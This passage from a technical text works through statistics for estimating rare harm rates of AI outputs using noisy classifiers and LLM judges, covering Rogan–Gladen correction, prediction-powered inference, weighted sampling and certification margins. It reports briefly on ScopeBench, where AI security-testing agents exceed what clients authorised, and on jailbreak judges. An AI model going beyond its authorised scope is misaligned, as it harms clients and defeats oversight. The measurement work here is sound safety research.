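A 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from about zero to 1.4%, so we cannot tell from the data whether the policy is almost harmless or well over the limit. When harm is rare, the squared $\hat p$ makes the TPR term tiny, while the factor multiplying the FPR term is close to 1. The 40 false alarms in 2,000 could by chance have been 30 or 50, which would have made $\hat p$ 1.24% or 0.11%, respectively.

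Running the classifier on a million outputs instead of 100,000 would shrink the interval from ±0.70 to ±0.69 percentage points. The developer would need about 11,000 harmless reference labels to bring the interval's upper end down to 1%.

The estimate can also be negative. If the classifier had flagged 1.9% of the outputs, $\hat p$ would be −0.11%. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible value means the assumed error rates do not fit the data, perhaps because they come from a different population. In this example, chance alone could explain the negative estimate.

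*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to language models that grade other models' answers. Its interval adds a few imaginary observations to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples, and cuts off values below zero. In the running example, the interval goes from 0 to 1.3%. The paper also simulates a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels. For most true rates, an interval around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time.

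Instead of using the formula, the analyst can use the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from both the judged outputs and the calibration set, recomputing $\hat p$ each time and using the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) do this in *AuAu*, which measures how often language models endorse authoritarian views. On 1,000 realistic prompts, two of their corrected rates are 1.0% and 1.9%, with intervals of 0.3–2.3% and 0.7–3.9%. Some intervals are much wider on questionnaire items, where the behaviour is common. EuroLLM's corrected rate there is 52%, with an interval of 33–100%.

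### How many harmful and how many harmless labels

If a developer can afford 2,200 reference labels and can choose how many go to harmful outputs, the variance formula determines the best split. Lee and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\left(\frac1{\hat q}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{TPR}}}.$$

They first label a small pilot sample, such as ten outputs of each kind, to get rough error rates, and then divide the rest of the budget according to this ratio.

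The approximation assumes that the classifier is nearly perfect, so that $\hat q$ can stand in for $\hat p$, but in the running example $\hat q$ is almost four times $\hat p$. As a result, the approximation gives about 17 harmless labels for each harmful one, while minimising the variance directly gives 68. This difference hardly affects the interval. With 2,200 labels, the approximation gives ±0.69 points, the exact optimum ±0.68 and an even split ±0.94. The pilot is a bigger weakness when harm is rare, because ten harmless outputs will usually contain no false alarms, whether the FPR is 2% or 0.1%.

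A developer with long experience of a classifier may know more about it than one calibration set shows. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such knowledge to restrict TPR and FPR to plausible ranges during estimation, which lowers the variance when reference labels are scarce but introduces a small bias. In the running example, if earlier audits had established that the FPR lies between 1.8% and 2.2%, the estimated harm rate would lie between 0.46% and 0.91%, apart from small errors in the other two inputs. The reliability of this range depends on the accuracy of the earlier audits.

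### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the measured rate without estimating TPR or FPR. It needs reference labels on a random sample of the policy's own outputs. Suppose people label a sample of 2,000 outputs and find that 14 are harmful. The classifier missed 1 of the 14 and flagged 40 of the 1,986 harmless outputs.

1. Average the classifier's labels over the 100,000 judged outputs. This gives 2.6%.
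2. For each of the 2,000 outputs, subtract the classifier's label from the reference label. The result is +1 for the missed output, −1 for each of the 40 false alarms and 0 for the rest, so the average is −39/2,000, or −1.95%.
3. Add the two numbers. The estimate is 0.65%.

In symbols, with $y_j$ for a reference label and $\hat y_j$ for the classifier's label on the same output,

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{PPI}}=\hat q+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j-\hat y_j).$$

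This estimate is correct on average, however bad the classifier is, because the second step cancels any bias in the first.

Plain PPI counts every flag as one harmful output, although only about a quarter of the flags in this example are correct. A refinement called PPI++ gives the classifier's labels a weight $w$. It starts from the harm rate in the human labels and adds $w$ times the difference between the flag rate among all judged outputs and the flag rate among the 2,000 labelled ones. Here the human-labelled harm rate is 0.70%, the two flag rates are 2.60% and 2.65%, and the best weight is about 0.23, so the estimate is 0.70 + 0.23 × (2.60 − 2.65), or 0.69%.

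Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for every imperfect classifier that does better than chance. With the best weight, PPI++ reaches the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve from yes-or-no labels. Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance because it divides by TPR − FPR, which magnifies every error when the classifier is weak. When Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with TPR and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

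They also tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair, using a tenth of the votes for calibration and two language models as judges. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are close to useless, since a win rate can only lie between 0 and 100%. Even the PPI++ intervals were wider than the roughly 23 to 26 points that the 41 to 49 human calibration votes would give alone, so using these weak judges did not improve the estimate's precision.

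The simulations cover true rates from 10% to 90%, far above any harm limit. To compare the methods when harm is rare, the table applies the variance formulas to the running example. It assumes a true harm rate of 0.68%, 2,000 reference labels on randomly chosen outputs and 100,000 judged outputs.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.71 points |
| PPI | ±0.63 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.36 points |
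| PPI++ | ±0.32 points |

Counting the harmful outputs among the 2,000 outputs with reference labels, without using the classifier, gives an interval half as wide as the Rogan–Gladen one. Combining these labels with the 100,000 classifier labels in the best way narrows the interval only slightly further, about as much as 500 extra reference labels would.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for a corrected judge to beat human labels alone, assuming that the judge can label an unlimited number of outputs. At a harm rate of 1% and a TPR of 0.90, the judge's FPR would have to be below about 0.7%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers, was accurate enough at any win rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

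Rogan–Gladen is still useful for enforcing a harm limit because its calibration set need not come from the policy under test. Training changes the policy at every update, and collecting 2,000 careful human labels each time is impractical. If TPR and FPR stay the same, the old calibration set can be used to correct the new policy's flag rate.

PPI and PPI++ cannot reuse it in this way, because the average error depends on how common harm is in the calibration set. In simulations by Lee and colleagues where the calibration set and the judged answers differ only in the true rate, PPI becomes biased but Rogan–Gladen does not. In the running example, the original calibration set of 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless outputs contains 20 misses and 40 false alarms, so the average error is (20 − 40)/2,200, or −0.91%. PPI would give 2.6 − 0.91 = 1.69%, about two and a half times the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

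### Sampling for rare harm

Random sampling wastes most of the labelling effort when harm is rare. If 0.7% of outputs are harmful, about 1,986 of every 2,000 reference labels go to harmless outputs. Labelling suspicious outputs more often gives more information for the same money, provided that the estimate corrects for the uneven selection.

Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest. Each post has a risk score from an existing safety model, and its chance of entering the daily sample is proportional to

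$$\text{views}^{\nu}\times(\text{score}^{\gamma}+\epsilon).$$

In production, $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. Each sampled post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely as another to be sampled counts a tenth as much. The score affects only which posts are labelled, so a bad score makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The constant $\epsilon$ gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection. Without it, harmful posts that the safety model misses completely could never be sampled.

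Across three policy areas, the weighting raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. Absolute rates are confidential, so Dobi and colleagues measured precision in a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5%. Moving from $\gamma=0$ to $\gamma=1$ narrowed the interval by about 46%, which would otherwise take more than three times as many labels. Raising $\gamma$ to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. At $\gamma=4$, a fifth of the sampled posts were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma=1$ because a few posts with a tiny chance of selection received very large weights when selected. When they made the risk score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed unbiased.

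The same idea works for a language model, with the harm classifier's flags as the risk score. Of the 100,000 outputs in the running example, 2,600 are flagged and 97,400 are not. Suppose people label 600 of the flagged outputs and 1,400 of the unflagged ones. They should find about 142 harmful outputs among the flagged and 1 among the unflagged. Each labelled output represents 4.3 outputs if it is flagged and 70 if it is not. The estimate is therefore about 615 + 70 = 685 harmful outputs, or just under 0.7%.

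The usual formula gives an interval of ±0.16 points, less than half as wide as with 2,000 random labels, and its upper end is clearly below the limit. But the formula understates the upper end, because finding 1 harmful output among 1,400 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number of up to 5.6, and each additional one would add 0.07 points. An interval that accounts for this has an upper end of about 1.0%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from harm that the classifier missed rather than from false alarms, since people have checked a large sample of the flags.

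The savings from such a design depend on how much the classifier's reliability varies between groups of outputs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) compares uneven with uniform allocation of human reviews across two groups. When the judge's scores explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 10% in the other, uneven allocation cut the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%.

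When harm is much rarer, even 100,000 outputs may not contain an example. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million can still occur thousands of times a day in a widely used model. Its method pauses generation at intervals, groups the unfinished answers and devotes more of the remaining computation to groups that seem more likely to produce the behaviour. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a different distribution, in which harm is more common, and weights each answer by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 answers drawn this way gave about the same harm estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones for most prompts in the StrongREJECT benchmark.

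These methods make rare outputs easier to find, but the outputs still need to be labelled. If a classifier with an FPR of 0.1% labels them, the measured rate of a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers would be about 0.1%, even with no sampling error.

### Error rates that do not carry over

The Rogan–Gladen interval accounts for sampling error, but not for a change in TPR or FPR between the calibration set and the outputs under test. If the FPR is 2.5% on the new outputs and the developer uses 2.0%, $\hat p$ is too high by about 0.56 points, more than half the harm limit. An equal error in the other direction makes $\hat p$ too low by the same amount, so the policy looks safer than it is. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

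Copying error rates from one classifier to another is unsafe because the rates can differ widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four automatic judges with the majority vote of human labellers on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier flagged 97% of the harmful answers, while three general-purpose models flagged 65%, 17% and 6%. The reported precision and accuracy imply FPRs between about 0.6% and 16%. For the weakest judge, TPR − FPR is about 0.05, so the correction multiplies any error in the measured rate by about 19.

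The same judge can have different error rates on two similar datasets. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents that carry out security tests go beyond what the client authorised. A language model judge reads the record of each run and labels it as a violation or not. On 100 calibration runs, each labelled by five people, the judge had an FPR of 34.6%. An expert then labelled 100 of the evaluation runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge's FPR on those runs was 9.5%. The judge found every violation in both sets.

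They used the second figure, an FPR of 9.5%, and this choice strongly affected their results. For Opus 4.8, the judge flagged 22.7% of the runs that an automatic check had not already proved to be violations. The corrected rate for these runs is 14.6%, but it would be −18% with an FPR of 34.6%. At that higher FPR, six of the eight models would have had a negative violation rate.

Some of the change may come from the labellers rather than the judge, since five people labelled the first set and one expert labelled the second. But a developer with only the first set would still have got the same impossible numbers. The error was large enough to be obvious here, but if the first FPR had been 12%, every model but one would have had a plausible corrected rate, and nobody would have had reason to doubt it.

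The most direct protection is to draw new calibration labels from the outputs under test. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and monitors the two error rates. It normally reports the uncorrected rate, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated FPR exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the FPR is 77% of the measured rate, so the correction is needed from the start.

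### Errors in the reference labels

All of these methods assume the reference labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that if the annotators make mistakes, the estimated TPR and FPR measure how well the classifier agrees with them, which may differ from how well it detects harm.

People disagree about such labels. In the calibration data that Caldwell and colleagues used, the five annotators were unanimous on only 68 of 100 runs, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers had a false positive rate (FPR) 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another, measured against subject experts' labels. The single reviewer's FPR in the first area must have been at least 2.7%, because some automatic labellers had an FPR 2.7 points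 lower. On a policy with a true harm rate of 0.68%, a reviewer with a 2.7% FPR would mark about 3% of outputs as harmful, or fewer if ordinary outputs are easier to label.

A little algebra shows what this does to the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Let $c$ be the share of outputs labelled harmless that are really harmful, and $d$ the share of outputs labelled harmful that are really harmless. If the classifier treats mislabelled outputs like others of their true kind, the estimate becomes, apart from sampling error,

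$$\hat p=\frac{p-c}{1-c-d}.$$

Errors among the supposedly harmful outputs change the estimate only slightly, from 0.68% to 0.76% with $d=10\%$. Errors among the supposedly harmless outputs raise the apparent FPR, which lowers the estimate by about the same amount and makes the policy look safer than it is. If 20 of the 2,000 supposedly harmless outputs are really harmful, the classifier correctly flags 18 of them, but these count as false alarms. The apparent FPR rises from 2% to 2.88%, and $\hat p$ falls to −0.32%. With only 4 such outputs, $\hat p$ is 0.48%.

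The size of $c$ depends on where the calibration outputs come from. If they are a random sample from a policy with a harm rate of 0.68%, annotators who miss a fifth of the harmful outputs leave only 0.14% of the harmless group mislabelled, and the estimate is 0.55%. If half of the calibration outputs are harmful, as might happen in a collection of successful attacks, annotators who miss only 2% of the harmful outputs leave about 2% of the harmless group mislabelled, and the estimate is −1.3%. Taking the harmless calibration outputs from ordinary traffic, where there is little harm to overlook, and collecting harmful examples elsewhere is therefore safer. The harmful examples may then give a wrong TPR, but the estimate is less sensitive to that error. With a TPR of 0.70 instead of 0.90, $\hat p$ would be 0.88%.

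The quality check in Safe RLHF, which accepted batches with a tenth of the labels wrong, is far too loose for this purpose.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* also shows how to correct a classifier's estimated error rates for annotators' mistakes. If the annotators' error rates are known, the counts of flagged outputs they label harmful and harmless give two equations. The two unknowns are the share of all outputs that are flagged and truly harmful, and the share that are flagged and truly harmless. Solving the equations recovers the classifier's real error rates. The method requires first measuring the annotators' errors against a more accurate standard, and it assumes that annotators and the classifier make mistakes independently given the true label.

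The ScopeBench data suggest that the judge and the annotators do not err independently. Of the judge's nine false positives on the calibration runs, eight were runs that one or two of the five annotators had also marked as violations. Borderline cases are hard for both the judge and the annotators. Shared blind spots are a worse problem because they produce no disagreement that would reveal them. If a further 0.3% of outputs contain a kind of harm that neither the annotators nor the classifier detect, these outputs count as harmless and correctly unflagged, and every estimator described here omits them from the harm rate.

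## How large must the safety margin be?

Even a correctly converted harm limit is right only on average. Suppose the estimate $\hat p$ is unbiased and is too high as often as it is too low. If training holds $\hat p$ at 1%, the true harm rate is above 1% about half the time. A *safety margin* lowers the enforced limit so that this happens rarely.

### The margin as a quantile of the error

Write $\hat p=p+e$, where the error $e$ is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. If training holds $\hat p$ at $\alpha-M$, the true rate is $\alpha-M-e$, which is over the limit whenever $e$ falls below $-M$. The developer chooses a *failure probability* $\delta$, the accepted chance of ending up over the limit without noticing, and solves for the margin:

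$$M=z_{1-\delta}\,\sigma .$$

Here $z_{1-\delta}$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. For 5% it is 1.645.

In the running example, with 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless calibration outputs, $\sigma$ is 0.36 percentage points for a policy at the limit of 1%. The margin at the 5% level is therefore 0.59 points, so the developer has to keep the estimated rate at or below 0.41% to be reasonably sure that the true rate is at most 1%.

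| Failure probability | $z$ | Margin with 2,000 harmless labels | Margin with 20,000 harmless labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.46 points | 0.17 points |
| 5% | 1.645 | 0.59 points | 0.21 points |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.83 points | 0.30 points |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.11 points | 0.40 points |

With 2,000 harmless labels and a failure probability of 0.1%, the safety margin is larger than the harm limit, so even a policy that did no harm would fail the constraint check more often than not.

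This formula covers only random error. If the classifier's error rates have changed since calibration, the margin also needs a term based on a bound on the resulting bias.

### A test on the flag rate

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the random part into a formal test. The hypothesis to be disproved is that the model is unsafe:

$$H_0:\ p\ge\alpha\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ p<\alpha .$$

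The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that the model is unsafe, so with too little data to reject $H_0$, the model stays uncertified. A type I error means certifying an unsafe model, and the test should keep its probability at $\delta$. A type II error means failing to certify a safe one.

The test works on the measured harm rate and the converted limit $\alpha'$. Feng and colleagues estimate $\alpha'$ from the calibration set and certify the model if the measured rate $\hat q$ is below

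$$c=\hat\alpha'-z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\hat\alpha'(1-\hat\alpha')}{n}+\alpha^2\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}} .$$

As before, $n$ is the number of judged outputs, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless calibration outputs. TPR and FPR here stand for the estimated rates. The formula sets $p=\alpha$ because an unsafe model is hardest to catch when its harm rate is exactly at the limit.

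In the running example, $\hat\alpha'$ is 2.88%. The terms under the root correspond to standard errors in the flag rate of 0.053 points for the judged outputs, 0.021 points for the TPR and 0.310 points for the FPR. The FPR term dominates, as it did in the variance of $\hat p$. Combined in quadrature, the three give 0.315 points, which multiplied by 1.645 is 0.52. The critical value is therefore 2.88 − 0.52 = 2.36%, and in the multiplier update the program would compare $q$ with this value instead of 2.88%. Dividing the 0.52 points of flag rate by TPR − FPR, which is 0.88, gives the 0.59 points of true harm rate in the table.

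The policy in the running example has a flag rate of 2.6% and an estimated harm rate of 0.68%. It fails the test, although the estimate is well below 1%. With 20,000 harmless labels and the same error rates, the critical value would be 2.69% and the policy would pass.

A second theorem gives the chance of a type II error. In the running example, it implies that a policy with no harm passes about 87% of the time and a policy with a true harm rate of 0.68% passes about 23% of the time. With 20,000 harmless labels, the second policy passes about 80% of the time.

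Five sixths of this 0.59-point margin comes from having to estimate the classifier's error rates. If the TPR and FPR were known exactly, the margin in the running example would be 0.10 points. Feng and colleagues prove that an "oracle" version of their test, which is given the exact rates, always makes fewer type II errors than the original when there are many judged outputs.

Restricting TPR and FPR to a plausible range can close part of the gap. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues found that this reduced type II errors most when the calibration set had fewer than 50 examples. In the running example, setting the lowest plausible FPR to 1.8% would give a margin of about 0.33 points. But if the real error rates lie outside the range, the test can certify unsafe models more often than it should, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

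### How far the 5% can be trusted

The abstract of *Noisy but Valid* promises control of the type I error in finite samples. The theorem is weaker:

$$\Pr(\text{certify an unsafe model})\ \le\ \delta+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m_0}}\right).$$

The $O$ means that the bracket is multiplied by an unspecified constant. With 200 harmful calibration outputs, $1/\sqrt{m_1}$ is 0.07, larger than the 0.05 it is added to. So the theorem shows that the error approaches 5% as all three samples grow, but gives no usable number for a particular calibration set.

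The test's actual error rate can be calculated directly from the binomial distribution. In the running example, a policy at the limit passes about 3.5% of the time, so the test is slightly stricter than its nominal error rate implies. This is because such a policy passes mainly when the calibration set happens to contain too many false alarms, and in those cases the formula also overestimates the variance, which widens the margin.

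Errors in the TPR have the opposite effect. Suppose the low-recall classifier has a true TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.001, and the developer knows the FPR precisely but has only six harmful outputs from which to estimate the TPR. If the classifier happens to flag five or six of them, the developer overestimates the TPR and sets the limit too high. The estimated variance also shrinks, reaching zero if the classifier flags all six. As a result, a policy at the limit passes about 11% of the time, more than twice the intended rate. This is a realistic problem when harm is rare, because at a harm rate of 1%, a random sample of 600 outputs would contain about six harmful ones.

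The theorem states the 5% for a given calibration set, but the proof averages over the estimates of TPR and FPR, which vary from set to set, so the 5% may not hold for the set a developer actually draws. In the running example, about one calibration set in 75 would contain 55 or more false alarms instead of the expected 40. With 55, the critical value rises to 3.02%, and policies with true rates up to about 1.16% pass more often than they fail. The developer could not detect this error by sampling fresh outputs from the policy, and it would affect every policy tested against the same set.

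An example in the paper's appendix has the same cause. A toxicity classifier with a true error rate of 41% was tested against a limit of 30%, using 25 calibration comments. The judge's FPR was estimated at 53% from 17 comments. This raised the converted limit to 67%, so the measured rate of 44.7% was well below it and the test certified the classifier. Two other draws of 25 comments from the same data gave FPRs of 0% and 8%.

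In the main experiments, Feng and colleagues repeated each test 1,000 times. They certified small language models as toxicity classifiers on two collections of online comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, using a larger model to judge whether each classification was wrong. On the SafeRLHF data, they certified the safety of Alpaca-7B's answers, treating the human labels as the truth. Type I error stayed controlled at the 5% level in all of these experiments. The test certified safe models more often than human labels alone did when the judge was good, but less often when it was poor. Tests built on prediction-powered inference usually did better than this test, but not as well as the oracle.

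These results provide little evidence about a limit of 1%. The limits ranged from 1% to 99%, but the model and the data fixed the true failure rate, and a type I error is likely only when the limit is close to that rate. For example, a classifier that is wrong 41% of the time is easy to reject at a limit of 1%. The authors also warn that the normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and very small calibration sets.

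They also warn against choosing the judge on the calibration data. If the data must be reused, they recommend a standard correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the failure probability by the number of candidates. With that correction, a developer who uses the calibration data to pick the best of five classifiers has to test at 1% instead of 5%, which raises the margin in the running example from 0.59 to 0.83 points.

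### When human labels alone give a smaller margin

A developer could also skip the classifier, label a random sample by hand and test the harm rate directly. *Noisy but Valid* derives when the classifier is worth using. For large samples, its test makes fewer type II errors than human labels alone if and only if

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2>\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{p}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{1-p}\right].$$

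The total number of human labels cancels out because the condition assumes that the calibration set is a random sample of the policy's outputs and that the supply of judged outputs is unlimited. For a harm rate near the limit of 1% and a TPR of 0.90, the FPR must be below about 0.7%, which agrees with the condition of Lee and colleagues. The running example's classifier has an FPR of 2%, nearly three times that value. The low-recall classifier also fails, despite its FPR of 0.1%, and would need a TPR of about 0.59 to pass.

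The condition is stricter for safer policies. If the true rate is 0.5% and the limit is still 1%, it requires an FPR below about 0.22%. That threshold is somewhat too strict, because the derivation assumes a narrower margin for the human-only test than the paper's procedure uses.

The paper also gives a version for calibration sets with a chosen mix of harmful and harmless outputs, which keeps the two counts separate. The running example, with 200 harmful and 2,000 harmless outputs, fails this version too. If people instead labelled 2,200 random outputs of the policy, the margin would be 0.35 points rather than the classifier's 0.59, but they would have to label a new sample for every new policy.

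### Exact bounds for rare harm

With human labels there is no need for a normal approximation. If people label $n$ random outputs and find $k$ harmful ones, the developer can calculate how often a policy exactly at the limit would look at least this good, and certify only if

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}\le\delta .$$

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest harm rate that an exact binomial test at level $\delta$ does not reject. The true harm rate exceeds this bound with probability at most $\delta$, whatever the sample size. Feng and colleagues suggest the bound for rare failures.

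If the sample contains no harmful outputs, the sum reduces to $(1-\alpha)^n$. At 5% this gives an upper bound on the harm rate of about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. So 300 clean outputs support a limit of 1%, 3,000 support 0.1%, and a limit of one in 100,000 takes 300,000. (A two-sided 95% interval is looser. For 100 clean outputs, it goes up to 3.6% or 3.7% rather than 3.0%.)

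A plan that allows no harmful outputs needs the fewest labels but rejects many good policies. The table shows plans for a limit of 1% and a failure probability of 5%.

| Harmful outputs allowed | Labels needed | Chance that a policy with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 98% |

The developer has to fix the plan before looking at the labels, because someone who starts with 299 outputs, finds a harmful one and continues to 473 has had two chances to pass.

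The normal approximation would accept a policy after 268 labels with no harmful outputs, whereas the exact test requires 299. A policy with a harm rate exactly at the limit would pass the 268-label test 6.8% of the time. With 2,000 labels, the exact test allows 12 harmful outputs. The sample of 2,000 in the earlier discussion of prediction-powered inference contained 14, so it would fail, with an upper bound on the harm rate of about 1.09%.

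If the labels come from a classifier, the developer has to divide the $3/n$ bound by the TPR. For the low-recall classifier, 300 unflagged outputs show only that the true rate is below about 2%.

When TPR and FPR are also estimates, an exact bound has to cover three unknown rates at once. Epidemiologists met this problem in April 2020, when they surveyed Santa Clara County, California, to estimate how many people had antibodies to the new coronavirus. About 1.5% of the 3,300 participants tested positive, not far above the test's estimated false positive rate of 0.5%. DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021) simulated surveys of this kind in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*. The usual delta-method interval, which should contain the true rate 95% of the time, did so only 90.4% of the time, and the bootstrap interval did so slightly less often.

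A rough calculation suggests that most of the intervals that miss the true rate come from calibration samples that happen to contain no false positives, when two were expected. These intervals lie too high. That would mislead a survey of an epidemic, but for a harm limit it only makes the estimate too cautious.

DiCiccio and colleagues also tried projection, a simple method with guaranteed coverage. It computes an exact interval for each of the three rates, wide enough that all three contain their true values with 95% probability, and then takes the worst combination. For an upper bound on harm, this is the highest plausible flag rate with the lowest plausible FPR and TPR. The resulting intervals for the harm rate covered the true value in essentially every simulation and were on average 46% longer than the delta-method intervals. In the running example, a one-sided version requires a flag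 rate below about 2.13%, a margin of about 0.85 points instead of 0.59.

*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that gives a less wasteful margin but takes much more computing. For each candidate prevalence, the method searches through the plausible combinations of the three rates, simulates data from each, and discards the candidate only if no combination could easily have produced the survey's result. The paper's data also show how unreliable the approximations are at low rates. From the same counts, the upper end of the interval, which a harm limit depends on, was 3.5% with the delta method (in a version that rules out negative values) and 1.93% with the bootstrap.

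### Bias needs an allowance of its own

Suppose that on the new policy's outputs the FPR may be lower than in the calibration set by up to $b_F$, and the TPR lower by up to $b_T$. Both changes reduce the number of flags at a given harm rate and so hide harm. The margin then has two parts:

$$M=\underbrace{\frac{(1-\alpha)\,b_F+\alpha\,b_T}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{z_{1-\delta}\,\sigma}_{\text{random error}} .$$

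If the FPR could drop by 0.2 percentage points and the TPR by 10, the bias part of the margin is (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.88, or 0.34 percentage points.

| Harmless reference labels | Random part | Bias part | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.59 points | 0.34 points | 0.93 points |
| 20,000 | 0.21 points | 0.34 points | 0.55 points |
| 200,000 | 0.12 points | 0.34 points | 0.46 points |

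The first tenfold increase in labels removes 0.38 points and the second only 0.09. No amount of labelling brings the total below 0.34.

The formula is easy to apply once the bounds $b_F$ and $b_T$ are known, but a calibration set cannot supply them. In ScopeBench, the same judge's FPR was 25 percentage points lower on the evaluation runs than on the calibration runs. An allowance for a drop of that size would be many times larger than any sensible harm limit.

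The clearest evidence that bias and random error behave differently comes from *Neyman–Pearson classification*. The goal is to keep the rate of a classifier's more serious error below a limit $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, while making as few errors of the other kind as possible. For example, a hospital might require that a screening tool miss at most 10% of ill patients. In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) study what happens when some of the training labels are wrong.

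Some patients labelled ill are actually healthy. When a good tool calls them healthy, this counts as a miss under the noisy labels, so the measured miss rate is too high. If the developer ignores the noise and enforces the limit $\alpha$ on the measured rate, the true miss rate stays below $\alpha$, although the tool raises many unnecessary alarms. The running example is similar, but ignoring the noise is unsafe with the low-recall classifier.

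Yao and colleagues correct the limit by estimating the excess,

$$D=\frac{1-m_{\text{ill}}}{m_{\text{ill}}-m_{\text{healthy}}}\,\bigl(s_{\text{ill}}-s_{\text{healthy}}\bigr),$$

where $m_{\text{ill}}$ and $m_{\text{healthy}}$ are the shares of truly ill patients among those labelled ill and those labelled healthy, and $s_{\text{ill}}$ and $s_{\text{healthy}}$ are the shares of the same two groups that the tool calls ill. With values of 0.95, 0.05, 0.88 and 0.25, $D$ is 3.5 points. A measured miss rate of 12% then corresponds to a true one of 8.5%.

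Their method also includes a margin for random error, computed from the binomial distribution. As in the zero-events calculation, setting the threshold requires at least $\log\delta/\log(1-\alpha)$ cases, or 59 when $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%.

The correction needs $m_{\text{ill}}$ and $m_{\text{healthy}}$, which cannot be determined from the noisy labels, so Yao and colleagues ask experts for a lower bound on the amount of noise. Their simulations show why it has to be a bound. The true values of $m_{\text{ill}}$ and $m_{\text{healthy}}$ were 0.95 and 0.05, and the limit on the serious error and the accepted chance of exceeding it were both 10%. The table shows how often the trained classifier exceeded the limit in 1,000 runs.

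| Training cases per class | Noise overestimated (0.93, 0.07) | Noise known exactly | Noise underestimated (0.97, 0.03) | Noise ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.6% | 7.8% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 21.8% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 32.4% | 10.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 46.2% | 8.7% | 0.5% | 0% |

An error of two points in the assumed noise does modest damage with 200 cases but makes the method fail almost half the time with 2,000. With the smaller sample, the margin is wide enough to partly offset the bias this error causes. As the sample grows, the random part of the margin shrinks while the bias remains, so the classifier settles closer to the wrong limit.

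Underestimating the noise preserves the guarantee but loses some accuracy. With 2,000 cases per class, the rate of the less serious error was 23.0% when the noise was underestimated, 20.1% when it was known and 26.8% when it was ignored. According to further simulations in the paper, an unbiased estimate of the noise does not work, because it is too high about half the time, which is the same problem that made a margin necessary.

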